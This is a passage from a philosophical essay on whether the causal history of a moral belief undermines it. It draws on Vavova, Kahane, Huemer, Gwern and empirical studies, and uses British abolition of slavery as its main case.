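In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by their meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

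White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory both helps to cause his belief and is his ground for it, whereas Cohen's choice of university seems to be only a cause. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, White thinks that such causes are worrying only because they point to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because clever people at Harvard disagree with him, or would if asked, and his own biography gives him no further reason to worry.

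Vavova replies that an influence can be alarming even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, their agreement would not be reassuring. She regards disagreement and irrelevant influences as different kinds of evidence of error. Such evidence can also come from a psychology experiment or from learning that a textbook is out of date.

She also rejects Ronald Dworkin's view that a person with good reasons for a belief can count himself lucky to have had the upbringing that led him to it. As a counterexample, she imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that half the participants saw subliminal cues that made them misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pet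 therapy obviously works, so you must have been in the lucky half. The experimenters might also have been primed at some time, as anyone might, but they have no particular reason to think so, whereas what they told you makes your error probable rather than merely possible.

Vavova therefore proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think themselves mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the belief or on the arguments and evidence for it. A participant with a 70 per cent chance of having seen the cues should be more worried than one with a 30 per cent chance.

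By this standard, Cohen did have a problem. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. At least one group had to be wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard students. He could have kept his view if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was far more charismatic than Oxford's, and that Harvard students were therefore more likely to copy their teacher.

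The woman in Bristol can compare her upbringing with that of a merchant's son in 1740 in the same way. His city made money from the slave trade, and few of the people he knew would have heard about the crossing from anyone who had survived it as a captive. These are reasons to think he was badly placed to judge the trade, whatever her own opinion of it, because having a stake in the answer or hearing only one side makes almost any question harder to judge well. So it need not trouble her much that she would have accepted the trade in 1740. Such a difference is harder to find between two people today who have equal access to the facts and no money at stake, but whose families taught them opposite views about eating animals.

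Vavova notes that an irrelevant influence can be a sign that someone has failed to meet her own standards, for instance by accepting a weak argument because it was familiar. This is so even if the same evidence can make more than one conclusion reasonable, as some philosophers hold in the hope of avoiding the worry. Other cases may call for something short of revision. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's origin is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. He argues that it can still give the believer a practical reason to respond. The believer could start by reading the best arguments on the other side.

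### Judging reliability without moral premises

Vavova advises judging a process without relying on the view it produced. That is easy with the pet-therapy data, because psychologists can measure what subliminal cues do. It is less clear how anyone could show that a process is a bad guide to moral truth without already having some moral views.

We can sometimes tell that a moral verdict is uninformative without relying on a moral theory, because the process that produced it would give the same verdict whatever it was judging. The doting mother's approval is worthless as evidence because she approves of everything her son does, and we can see this without deciding which of his actions were admirable. Similarly, the spiteful merchant would have condemned his competitor's trade whether it was in slaves or buttons.

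The sugar market is different, because we can't call its influence off-track without making a moral claim. Suppose a planter thinks that slavery is acceptable only as long as the nation's prosperity depends on it. By his standard, an opinion that turned against slavery when sugar became less profitable is on track, because it responded to the fact that he thinks matters. To disagree with him, we have to say that profits can't justify slavery. Nearly everyone now accepts that claim, but the history does not establish it.

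Some well-known debunking arguments have a moral premise of this kind. Many people think it right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the same five. Joshua Greene suggests that natural selection gave humans a strong reaction to close-up violence, which is ancient, and no such reaction to newer, more indirect ways of killing. Peter Singer, quoted by Kahane, responds to this suggestion that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. That is a moral judgement, and someone who thinks it matters whether you use a person's body as a tool could accept all of Greene's evolutionary history and still object to the push.

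Brophy (2009), in *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, is more hopeful. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Brophy wants to begin by removing judgements that arose under conditions known to lead to error, and he argues that this screening need not be circular. His approach works well for conditions that impair judgement on every subject, such as exhaustion or a bribe. Emotion is more difficult, and Brophy says that it can make a judgement either more or less credible. A slave-ship surgeon who has just come up from below deck may be too horrified to think clearly, or may be the only person present who understands what the trade involves. It is hard to tell which without some idea of how morally bad the conditions below deck were.

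Proving a moral process reliable is harder still, since nobody has an agreed list of correct views to check its results against.

Vavova compares her principle with a stricter one, on which people should lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think that they are *not* mistaken. White thinks that worries like Cohen's rest on something like the stricter principle. He is suspicious of it because it leads to scepticism about nearly everything, since nobody has independent grounds for trusting all of their faculties at once. According to Vavova, he concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to endorse their own reasoning without independent grounds. She thinks this allows too much, since it would seem to excuse the participant who tells himself that he was in the lucky half. Her own principle avoids general scepticism more simply, because it requires revision only where there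 is positive evidence of error.

Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left to judge with, so he can't have an independent reason to doubt it, and under her principle he may go on believing in it. Uncomfortably, the principle would also allow a planter whose whole moral outlook rested on the right to own people to go on believing in that right. Perhaps no real planter was in that position. Most had views about cruelty, honesty and family that did not rest on slavery, and some of those views could have given them reason to doubt that right.

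People usually assess a disputed moral judgement using others that are not in dispute. They might assume that torture for amusement is wrong and that promises matter, and then ask whether the influence that shaped their opinion of slavery has led people to respect or violate these judgements. The result depends on the assumptions, just as the result of testing a thermometer depends on the instruments it is compared with. The test is still informative, because the influence could fail it.

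### How far the doubt spreads

A debunker needs to make sure that her argument does not also apply to her own beliefs. Kahane gives the example of Singer, who suspects that many people oppose abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. Nietzsche also thought that Christianity had distorted Western morality, but he would have regarded Singer's concern for everyone's welfare as one of the distortions.

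The problem gets worse when the explanation is evolutionary. Greene is uncomfortable saying that we may ignore distant children in need when evolution happened to make us respond only to nearby ones. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why nearby children move us. If an evolutionary origin discredits our indifference to distant children, it seems to discredit our concern for nearby ones too, and we could restore consistency by caring about neither. He compares this to a man who feels compelled to count the blades of grass in his own garden. If that is pointless, the fact that his garden is nothing special gives him no reason to count all the grass in the world.

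Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have each argued that natural selection shaped our moral or evaluative beliefs in general, favouring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Street presents this as a dilemma for people who believe in moral truths independent of our attitudes. If the argument succeeds and such truths exist, even the belief that pain is bad looks unjustified. Kahane doubts that anyone has yet explained fully how evolution produced our moral beliefs, partly because they vary too much between and within cultures for a simple evolutionary account to cover them all. But he thinks that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will discredit far more than the few views its users want to reject.

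In the worked example, the argument tripled the reader's odds only because she could judge its quality independently. Suppose she would find such an argument convincing 60 per cent of the time if the view were correct and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3. If the upbringing that gave her the view also made its supporting arguments sound good, she might find them convincing 60 per cent of the time either way. The ratio would then be 1, and under process B her confidence would fall back to 0.5. If she thinks there is an even chance that her upbringing had this effect, the 20 per cent figure rises to 40 per cent. The ratio is then 60 to 40, or 1.5, and her confidence should be 0.6.

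Kahane criticises Parfit for a related reason. Some beliefs, perhaps including the belief that pain is bad in itself, rest only on an intuition. Kahane says that if someone debunks that intuition, it is misleading to describe the question as still open, because there is no longer any reason to look for another justification.

How much of this applies to slavery depends on which cause is supposed to debunk the belief that slavery is wrong. The sugar market can explain, at most, what changed between about 1780 and 1833. Britons had thought it wrong to seize and beat an innocent person long before that, and planters agreed when the victim was a member of their own family. One can argue from this shared conviction that slavery is wrong unless something justifies an exception for Africans, and the sugar market does not explain that starting point. The woman in Bristol can rely on this argument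 even if she accepts the most cynical history of abolition, although she should still ask whether her upbringing made her overlook some reply to it.

Natural selection might explain the shared conviction, and as Kahane's example of the grass-counter shows, extending a conviction consistently can't give it more support than it had to begin with. But this wider doubt can't make the defence of slavery more credible than the opposing side, because it applies equally to the planter's respect for property and his concern for his own welfare.

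### If the view were incorrect

The worked example assumes that we can ask how likely a society would be to adopt a view if the view were incorrect. For some moral views, we can easily imagine this. Whether Britons had a duty to stop buying West Indian sugar depended partly on whether a boycott would do any good, and that could have turned out either way. Basic moral truths seem different. If it is wrong to own and beat someone who has done nothing to deserve it, many philosophers would say that it is wrong in every possible world that is otherwise exactly like ours. On their view, it is hard to make sense of asking what Parliament would have done if slavery had been acceptable, just as it is hard to make sense of asking what a bookkeeper would have written if seven and five had not made twelve.

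On the standard logical treatment, every conditional that starts from an impossible supposition is true. Since slavery could not have been acceptable, it is true both that Britons would still have condemned it if it had been acceptable and that they would not have. Neither conditional can help show whether the process that led them to condemn slavery was a reliable guide to moral truth.

This doesn't make every process for reaching basic moral truths a good one. Suppose a broken calculator displays 12 whatever keys you press. It gives the right sum for seven and five, and that sum could not have been different. You still have no reason to trust the calculator. Since the sum of seven and five can't change, the way to test the calculator is to ask a different question, such as seven and six, which it will get wrong.

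We can do something similar with moral change. The probabilities in the example can describe how a process performs across many moral questions, which is how the 100 proposed views were meant. The starting figure of 0.5 then measures the reader's ignorance and does not mean that slavery's wrongness is a matter of chance. We can also hold the truth fixed and change the circumstances. If Parliament would have gone on accepting slavery had sugar stayed profitable, its members could easily have held a false belief, even though the truth about slavery could not have been different.

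Both tests have difficulties. Someone has to choose the range of questions, and a process that does well on questions about cruelty may do badly on questions about property, while slavery involves both. Scoring the answers also requires moral premises, for the reasons already given.

The kind of luck involved matters to Mogensen's argument. He doubts that moral beliefs are undermined merely because natural selection did not favour true ones. He thinks a better reason for doubt is that our moral outlook may reflect accidents of ancestry. Whales, for example, have horizontal tail flukes because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, not because horizontal flukes work better in the sea than the vertical tails of fish. Some human moral convictions may have a similar origin. Darwin imagined people who had evolved to live like hive bees, among whom unmarried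 females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Vavova adds that an influence can be worrying even when it was no accident. If evolution had gone differently, it might have produced only slugs, leaving nobody to disagree with us, but this would not show that evolution made us good judges of right and wrong.

All of this assumes that there is something for moral beliefs to track. Kahane thinks that debunking arguments work only if moral truths are independent of our attitudes. He argues that if people's deepest concerns are themselves the source of value, it makes no sense to worry that those concerns came from a process that doesn't track the truth. That seems right about the deepest concerns, but most moral opinions are not among them. A Briton of 1800 might have cared above all about not inflicting undeserved suffering and still have approved of slavery because all his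 friends did. Even if his own concerns settle what is right for him, his friends' opinions would have been a poor guide to it.

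## Whether moral truth helps to explain moral change

Perhaps the British came to think slavery wrong partly because it was wrong. If so, their view did not just happen to result from conditions in the sugar market, and the people who inherited it have good reason to trust it. This would be a vindicating explanation, an account of a belief's causes meant to raise confidence in it. But it is not obvious how the explanation could work. Someone sees that the cat is on the mat because light travels from the cat to her eye, but no similar physical process connects the wrongness of slavery to the beliefs of a member of Parliament.

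### From a belief to its best explanation

Anyone who knows that a fact caused a belief already knows that the belief is true, which is why the first of Klement's argument forms is seldom useful. He adds two forms that start from less. They treat the existence of the belief as evidence and reason back to its likely cause. In his numbering they are:

6. Some person or group believes *p*. The best explanation is that the belief results from a chain of causes that includes the state of affairs making *p* true. So *p* is true.
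7. Some person or group believes *p*. The best explanation is that a certain process produced the belief, and that process is highly reliable. So *p* is true.

Klement published an everyday example of scheme 7 in 2002. He is sure the next summer Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember how he learned this. He knows he rarely forms such firm convictions by guessing, so he concludes that he probably read it in a newspaper, or found out in some equally reliable way, and that he is probably right.

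The moral version begins with the observation that people's moral intuitions are broadly similar, although few can say where theirs came from. Perhaps the best explanation is that there are objective moral truths, which people somehow reach through reason or a moral sense. Klement doesn't endorse this argument, but he suspects that many philosophers who give weight to moral intuitions rely on something like it.

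Klement's Scheme 6 is less circular than his first form because it begins only with the fact that people hold the belief. He admits that some circularity may remain, since it can be hard to show that a belief's truth best explains why people hold it without assuming that it is true. For example, a planter asked why abolitionism spread would not list the wrongness of slavery among the possible causes.

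Both schemes are also easy to attack, because a critic only has to offer a better explanation of the belief. Klement says that this explanation may appeal to the believers' culture, race or historical situation. Such a reply is fair, even though it looks exactly like the genetic fallacy, because the critic's opponent brought in the causes of the belief first. If the critic is right, the opponent's argument fails, though the belief may still be true.

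An explanation can also be the best available without being good enough to believe. Imagine a historian who thinks that exactly one of four explanations of British abolitionism is correct. She gives a 30 per cent chance to recognition of a moral truth, 25 per cent to commercial interest, 25 per cent to imitation of neighbours and 20 per cent to national pride. Recognition of a moral truth is the best of the four explanations, but she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that one of the others is correct.

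### Huemer's argument from convergence

One recent argument of this kind is a reply to Sharon Street's evolutionary dilemma for moral realists, who believe that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks and that people know some of them. Evolution's influence on our attitudes is either related to those truths or not. If it is not, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our attitudes were correct. If it is, then presumably our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths, which Street considers poor science. She thinks a better theory is that moral attitudes evolved because they made our ancestors respond to their circumstances in ways that helped them reproduce. Parents who feel they ought to protect their children will leave more descendants, whether or not the feeling corresponds to a moral truth.

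Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that debunkers like Street can't explain how moral opinion has changed. He claims that human values have become steadily more liberal, meaning that they increasingly recognise people as moral equals, promote respect for individual dignity, and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. His examples are changing attitudes to war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. He thinks the trend has lasted for millennia, has accelerated in the past two centuries and has reached almost every country. He argues that human genes can't have changed enough in that time to account for it.

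Huemer also does not think that cultures simply drifted. If opinion on each of his nine issues had been equally likely to move in a liberal or an illiberal direction, independently of the others, the chance of all nine becoming more liberal would have been 1 in 512. Huemer does not make this calculation, but he argues that so many changes in one direction, all fitting a single moral outlook, require an explanation. His explanation is that humanity is becoming more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct.

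He also describes how this could happen. People can learn some moral truths by reason alone, but emotion, self-interest and culture often mislead them. Some people are more sensitive to moral truth than others, but culture makes it hard for anyone to hold views radically unlike those of the people around them. Differing a little is fairly easy, so in a society with bad moral views, the more perceptive people will hold slightly better ones. Some of them gain influence and bring about reforms, and the next generation of reformers starts from a better position. Most other people learn their moral views from someone else, much as they learn their science.

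This would explain why moral change is usually gradual. It would also solve a puzzle that the essayist Gwern raises in *The Narrowing Circle*: if people can foresee which of their moral views later generations will reject, why don't they reject those views now? On Huemer's theory, a few people recognise moral errors before the rest, but most can't move so far from their neighbours' views in a single step.

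Huemer explains the trend by moral truth, and his argument resembles scheme 7, with reason as the reliable process. It does not fit scheme 6 because he holds that moral truths have no causal effects, so the wrongness of slavery can't have helped cause anyone to condemn it. His argument therefore requires both that there has been a trend and that reason produced it.

### Whether there is a trend

Gwern argues that people who believe the circle of moral concern keeps widening leave out the cases in which it narrowed. Ancient Greeks and Romans treated their gods as beings whose property and wishes everyone had to respect, and hardly anyone does now. The dead also count for less than they once did. People once endowed masses for their souls and could expect their descendants to tend their graves, whereas under modern law a will cannot bind property for ever. Europeans burned Egyptian mummies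 as fuel and ground them into paint.

Other practices have come and gone. According to Gwern, courts in parts of northern Europe used little torture before the Romans came, a good deal under Roman rule, and little again afterwards. Torture returned when centralising states revived Roman law, and those states later gave it up. Someone who looked only at this last change would see a trend away from torture.

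The omissions would undermine the calculation about the nine issues. If opinion on eighteen issues had drifted at random, about nine would have moved in a liberal direction. A list of only those nine would then look like a pattern that chance could hardly produce.

Some of Gwern's examples are weaker than others. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who denied that it is a moral advance to stop executing witches when you no longer believe they exist. By the same reasoning, people who stop sacrificing to Apollo because they think he doesn't exist have changed their minds about a fact, not become less moral. But a defender of the expanding circle has to apply the same test to apparent cases of expansion. If a Briton tolerated slavery only because he had heard that the captives were well treated, and turned against it when he learned otherwise, his moral principles did not change either.

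Huemer can also reply that his liberalism is about persons, so the fate of Apollo is irrelevant to it. That reply doesn't work for torture, which is on his own list, or for prisons. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Adam Gopnik estimates that at least fifty thousand American men wake up in solitary confinement every day. If modern states have replaced whipping with years alone in a cell, it is unclear how much less coercive they have become.

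Jinglin Zhou makes a more general objection in *Moral Progress and Grand Narrative Genealogy* (2024). A genealogy here is a causal history of a moral belief, and a grand narrative is meant to explain many such beliefs at once. Zhou argues that Huemer's version does not withstand the historical evidence, and doubts that his three liberal values belong together, because it is unclear why a belief in moral equality should be closely related to opposition to violence. Zhou prefers to study one moral change at a time, since the details that determine whether a belief is credible differ from case to case. This seems right even if Huemer's trend is real, because the overall trend would look the same if people had come to oppose torture through reasoning but colonialism through mere fashion.

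### Rival explanations of the trend

Even if opinion on all nine issues did move in a liberal direction, the odds of 1 in 512 count only against the idea that each opinion drifted separately. A common cause could have moved them all, and Nathan Cofnas proposes two. He suggests that many people adopt liberal values because they stand to gain from them, and that as societies grow richer they become better at suppressing violence, which makes it easier for their members to empathise with strangers. Cofnas argues that neither cause tracks moral truth, since natural selection gave us empathy for other reasons. If he is right, the convergence would have happened whether or not liberalism was correct, so it is no evidence for Huemer's view.

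Cofnas's second cause, empathy, may be how people learn what slavery is like for the enslaved, and someone who thinks suffering matters morally will want them to learn this. Calling empathy off-track therefore assumes a view about what matters morally. His first cause is harder to use in support of Huemer, because people can benefit from false views as easily as from true ones.

Jeroen Hopster also wants a naturalistic explanation, one that does not appeal to independent moral truths that people perceive by reason. Following Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, he suggests that moral reasoning consists of finding and removing inconsistencies among our attitudes. A Briton who thinks it wrong to seize and beat his neighbour may notice that he has no relevant reason to treat an African differently. If people keep doing this on one issue after another, their views will come to fit together. This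 coherence is part of what Huemer thought only moral truth could explain.

But removing inconsistencies does not always improve a person's views. An ethical egoist, who thinks that people should do only what benefits themselves, may also believe that he ought to give to charity at his own expense. He can become consistent by dropping his belief about charity. Similarly, a Briton could have made his views consistent by deciding that it was fine to seize and beat his neighbours too. Hopster's suggestion explains why moral views become more coherent, but not why people resolved the inconsistency in the slaves' favour. Huemer thinks that they used reason to work out which belief to give up. But they may just have been much more attached to their own safety than to the slave trade.

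Hopster thinks that Street can accept all this. On his reading, she claims only that natural selection gave humans some broad tendencies, which could lead to many different moral opinions. Her theory is therefore compatible with rapid change, but it explains less. An evolved tendency to cooperate may have contributed to both support for slavery and opposition to it, since planters cooperated with one another. To learn why opinion moved from support to opposition, we have to look at what happened after that tendency evolved.

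### The contingentist dilemma

A newer argument, the contingentist dilemma, begins with Huemer's own observation that moral views have changed too quickly for evolution to explain. It is aimed at non-naturalist realism, the theory that moral facts are independent of our attitudes, hold for everyone, cause nothing, and are known to us by rational intuition. The argument runs as follows:

1. Contingent influences shape our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
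2. Either these influences are related to the non-natural moral facts or they are not.
3. If they are not, they have almost certainly led our attitudes away from those facts.
4. If they are, they tend to give us knowledge of those facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to include such a relation.
5. So, either way, we do not know the non-natural moral facts.
6. If we do not know them, non-naturalist realism is false.
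7. So non-naturalist realism is false.

A "contingent" influence here is one that can change people's moral attitudes without making them reliably match the moral facts. People copy the opinions of their own group and avoid those of rival groups. They say in public what they think others want to hear, and may come to believe it. Huemer accepts that people learn most of their morality from others, but falsehoods spread the same way. Influences like these can also distort beliefs about ordinary facts, but people can check those beliefs by observation, which they can't do for moral facts that have no effects. For example, a child who has learned that a howling sound at midnight is a ghost can go outside and find that it is the wind.

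The second premise is logically true. The third repeats Street's reasoning, but blocks one of the main replies to her. David Enoch has suggested that survival is good. If so, evolution would have made us value something valuable, and our moral beliefs might be roughly correct even though nobody detected a moral truth. This reply is somewhat plausible for evolution, because humans are one species with one evolutionary history, but it is much less plausible for culture. Almost any moral view can become fashionable somewhere, so it would be strange if everything that makes moral views fashionable happened to favour true ones.

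The fourth premise is, in effect, that Huemer's theory is bad social science. A contrasting hypothesis is that trade makes people in different countries think better of one another, and so makes them less willing to go to war. It uses only familiar kinds of causes, and anyone can test it by checking whether attitudes improve and wars become rarer as trade grows. Huemer's theory requires moral facts that have no effects and a special faculty for knowing them. It doesn't indicate when or where a reformer will discover a moral truth. Grasping a moral truth may also feel exactly like grasping a falsehood, and look the same to everyone else. If the reformers were mistaken, the explanation fails completely. In its favour, the theory treats moral and scientific progress alike, and Huemer did not invent its assumptions just to explain moral change.

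The sixth premise is the easiest to deny, since someone could believe in non-natural moral facts and admit that nobody knows them, though few non-naturalists would want to admit that. The fourth premise is more doubtful than it looks. Numbers also cause nothing, and a historian could describe how arithmetic spread by mentioning only merchants, schools and account books, but it wouldn't follow that nobody knows that seven and five make twelve. A good social explanation of why people hold a belief need not mention what makes the belief true. Still, people with opposite interests get the same answer to a sum and can show each other their working, and it is hard to find an equally good way to check moral beliefs.

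Even if the dilemma succeeds, it is no defense of slavery. Someone who uses it has to assume that there has been some moral progress, and therefore that people have some moral knowledge. She rejects only one theory of what that knowledge is about. On other theories, moral facts depend on human attitudes or consist of natural facts, such as facts about how people live and what they suffer. Natural facts can have effects, so scheme 6 is available again if moral facts are natural facts.

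### Injustice as a cause

Peter Railton and Joshua Cohen have each argued that injustice can help bring an institution down. An unjust institution sacrifices some people's interests, and those people have reason to resist it. Slaves ran away, worked slowly and sometimes rebelled, so their owners had to pay for overseers and patrols. An arrangement that respected everyone's interests would not have needed so much force. Other things being equal, an unjust institution should therefore be less stable than a just one.

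Andrés Luco describes a similar mechanism. *Are ethical explanations explanatory?* (Lewry, Tsai and Lombrozo, 2024) summarises his account: injustice sometimes makes a society unhappy, unhappiness can lead to unrest, and unrest can lead to activism that aims to end the injustice. Luco's account answers Gilbert Harman, who sees no plausible way for moral facts to cause social change and so denies that they help to explain it.

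A sceptic will reply that hunger, beatings and separated families are enough for these explanations, so the word "injustice" adds nothing. But we often explain events at more than one level. An inspector may say that a bridge fell because its builders made it badly, and then point to the thin girders and missing bolts. The bad workmanship was part of the explanation even though it was not a further cause alongside the girders and bolts, and other faults could have brought the bridge down too. If the injustice of slavery consists in how owners treated slaves, someone who cites the injustice is citing that treatment under another description.

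This reply depends on a moral claim about which treatment is unjust. Prisons also conflict with the interests of the people held in them, need guards and sometimes have riots, but most people don't conclude that it is unjust to imprison murderers. Railton and Cohen therefore need to say that slavery frustrated *legitimate* interests, which a planter would have denied. Resistance also depends on how much power people have. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many societies, often because the enslaved had little chance of overthrowing it, and an institution that mistreated only infants might never face a revolt.

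There is also a gap between these theories and the question of justification, because injustice can help to bring down an institution without causing people to believe it unjust. If rebellions on an island became so expensive that slave owners freed everyone, while still believing they had every right to own them, the injustice of slavery would have helped to end it. But nobody's opinion would have changed, so there would be no new belief for this history to support.

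Suppose the owners' grandchildren, who have never lived with slavery, find it abhorrent. Injustice is then among the causes of their belief, but in a way that gives us little reason to trust it, because expensive rebellions can also end just institutions. If the islanders had rioted against a fair tax that paid for a hospital, and the government had abolished the tax, their grandchildren might have grown up thinking it an outrage. People who condemn whatever their society gave up long ago will sometimes be right, but the fact that a society gave up a practice does not show that the practice was wrong.

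The grandchildren's view would be better supported if they held it because of what slavery did to people. In an example closer to this, Nicholas Sturgeon suggests that opposition to slavery in the United States grew between the Revolution and the Civil War because slavery became more oppressive. If the opponents were responding to the oppression, and would have been less hostile to a milder system, then their opinion varied with something that plausibly makes slavery wrong. Sturgeon's explanation still can't persuade someone who denies that oppression makes slavery wrong. But it would show that the opponents were paying attention to the slaves, not only to their own profits or their neighbours.

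Zhou complains that Railton does not clearly specify which things are supposed to be causally connected. The island example shows why this matters, since a theory about institutions may be good history without showing whether anyone's moral beliefs are reliable.

### Whether people accept that slavery ended because it was wrong

According to Lewry and colleagues, Sturgeon expects most people to agree with his explanation, and takes their agreement as evidence that moral facts belong in ordinary explanations of social change. The three researchers tested whether people do accept such explanations. In their first study, 220 American adults each considered one of four changes in the United States: the abolition of slavery, votes for women, same-sex marriage, or the abolition of the death penalty, which was partly hypothetical. They rated four explanations from 1 (poor) to 7 (good).

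*Ethical Explanations*, a shorter paper by Lewry and Lombrozo about the same participants, gives the wording of the explanations for the abolition of slavery. The "ethical" explanation was that slavery is morally wrong. The "ethical belief" explanation was that people came to believe that owning slaves was morally wrong. A third, non-ethical explanation was that the Northern states, which depended less on slaves economically, won the Civil War. The fourth, which was deliberately circular, was that owning slaves was made illegal.

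Ethical explanations averaged 3.90 across the four changes, just below the middle of the scale, which the researchers had labelled an average explanation. Circular explanations averaged 2.69, and participants rated the non-ethical explanations highest. In the second study, 293 people rated how satisfying each explanation was instead of how good it was, and the results were much the same. Ethical explanations averaged 4.31 and circular ones 2.38, and the non-ethical explanations again did best.

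Both studies also asked participants about morality. Those who believed more strongly in moral progress gave higher ratings to ethical explanations, as did those who thought that when two people disagree about a moral question, at least one must be wrong. These associations were weak, and in the first study belief in progress accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. The same beliefs did not predict ratings of the "ethical belief" explanations, so participants were probably not treating "because it was wrong" as shorthand for "because people came to think it was wrong".

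The second study divided belief in moral truth into three parts. People rated ethical explanations more highly if they thought some acts are wrong even when nobody believes so, or that right and wrong depend on God. But it made no significant difference whether they thought moral truths are independent of culture. This makes it hard to say what view of morality was behind their answers, so it would be rash to count them as supporters of Huemer.

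The other two studies tested what people infer about someone who gives an ethical explanation. In the third study, 513 participants read about a character who predicted a change such as the end of the death penalty or a ban on handguns. The character said either that the change would happen because the practice was morally wrong or that social and economic pressures would cause it. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the character's belief in moral progress at 3.86 when the explanation was ethical and 3.61 when it was social and economic. They also thought the character who gave the ethical explanation was more likely to believe in moral facts that hold in every culture (3.85 versus 3.57).

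The economic explanation may merely have made the second character seem less interested in morality, so the fourth study gave 328 people two characters to compare. One always gave an ethical explanation. Depending on the group, the other gave a non-ethical explanation, gave an explanation that participants were not shown, or simply said that the practice was wrong. In every comparison, participants attributed a stronger belief in moral progress to the character with the ethical explanation. Even when the other character also condemned the practice, the averages were 4.17 for the character with the ethical explanation and 3.33 for the other. People evidently distinguish between saying that the death penalty is wrong and saying that it will end because it is wrong.

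These results support, to a degree, Sturgeon's guess about how people talk, but they are not evidence that the explanations are true. The participants were American users of an online research platform who had no historical records to examine, and being more convincing than a circular explanation is a low standard. More importantly, the participants who found the ethical explanations convincing tended to be those who already believed that the world improves morally. Someone who believes that will expect wrong practices to end, and will find "because it was wrong" a satisfying answer before looking at any evidence about slavery. To find out whether the wrongness of slavery changed anyone's mind, a historian would have to ask what the abolitionists knew about the lives of slaves, and whether they would have changed their minds without that knowledge.

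## Which causes of moral change weaken a view and which do not

Dividing the causes of a moral view into rational and non-rational ones misclassifies many of them. People who distrust a view because of its history often make this division. They count arguments and evidence as rational, and money, fear, fashion and party politics as non-rational, and they trust a view less the more it owes to non-rational causes. But a carefully argued pamphlet counts as rational even if its author invented the facts. An inheritance counts as non-rational because it teaches nobody anything about slavery, though it may leave the heir freer to think honestly about it.

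In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer divides the causes more finely. His list includes technology, the growth of societies, new knowledge, social movements and experiments with new ways of living. These distinctions are useful for writing a history, but a social movement can spread accurate testimony or baseless rumour, so we cannot judge whether to trust a view just by knowing that a movement spread it. We also need to know how the cause affected people's judgement.

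### Four kinds of cause

Some causes supply evidence about whether the view is correct. A famous example is the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which shows 454 people packed into its hold and is reproduced in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the historian Christopher Brown. Abolitionists circulated the diagram widely, and anyone who studied it learned something about conditions on the crossing.

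A bias-removing cause takes away something that kept people from judging well, though it is not itself a reason for a view. A clergyman whose patron owns a plantation may find it easier to think clearly about slavery after the patron dies.

Some causes spread a view whether or not it is correct. For example, Josiah Wedgwood's pottery designed a seal of a kneeling slave for the abolitionists, and the image soon appeared on jewellery and snuffboxes. Someone who bought a snuffbox because her friends had one, and adopted their view of slavery for the same reason, would have adopted a different view if her friends had held it.

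A distorting cause makes people judge worse than they would have without it, by keeping them from seeing good reasons or by making bad ones look good. One example is a planter's income from his estate, which distorts his judgment about slavery.

We can sort causes by asking whether each would have spread the view equally well had the view been mistaken. Where a moral claim could not have been false, we can ask instead what other views the cause would have spread. The diagram passes this test, because if the captives had travelled in comfort, an honest diagram would have shown that and turned few people against the trade. The patron's death also passes, though less directly. It frees the clergyman to respond to reasons he already has, and if the better reasons had favoured slavery, he would have responded to those too. Fashion fails, because decorating snuffboxes with an opinion can spread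 it whether or not it is correct.

Distorting causes also fail, and they often spread mistakes better than truths. Removing them, unlike removing a fashion, improves people's judgement. A planter might begin to think about slavery if he had no income from the estate, whereas someone who had never thought about it would not start just because the snuffboxes were gone.

### The planter who inherits a brewery

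Suppose a planter in Jamaica lives on the profits of an estate worked by slaves. He has read the abolitionists' pamphlets and found an answer to every argument in them. Then an uncle leaves him a brewery in Bristol that earns more than the estate ever did. He rereads the pamphlets and this time finds them convincing.

His conversion has an economic cause, the brewery he inherited from his uncle, and its profits are not evidence about whether slavery is wrong. A critic could fairly say that he would still be defending slavery if his uncle had lived. But while he needed the estate, he had a motive to find fault with any argument that threatened it, and the inheritance removed that motive.

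Some invented figures show how this could improve his judgement. Suppose he reads 100 good arguments against slavery and 100 bad ones, since people can argue badly for a true conclusion. While he depends on the estate, he accepts 10 of the good arguments and 1 of the bad ones. He is right about 109 of the 200 (the 10 good ones he accepts and the 99 bad ones he rejects), little better than tossing a coin. Once he owns the brewery, he accepts 80 of the good arguments and 20 of the bad ones, and is right about 160.

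Suppose instead that his uncle leaves him a large share in a company that grows sugar in India with hired labourers. The company will make a fortune if Parliament ruins the West Indian planters, so he sells the estate. He rereads the pamphlets, and they persuade him again. But he now wants the abolitionists to win, and accepts 95 of the good arguments and 90 of the bad ones.

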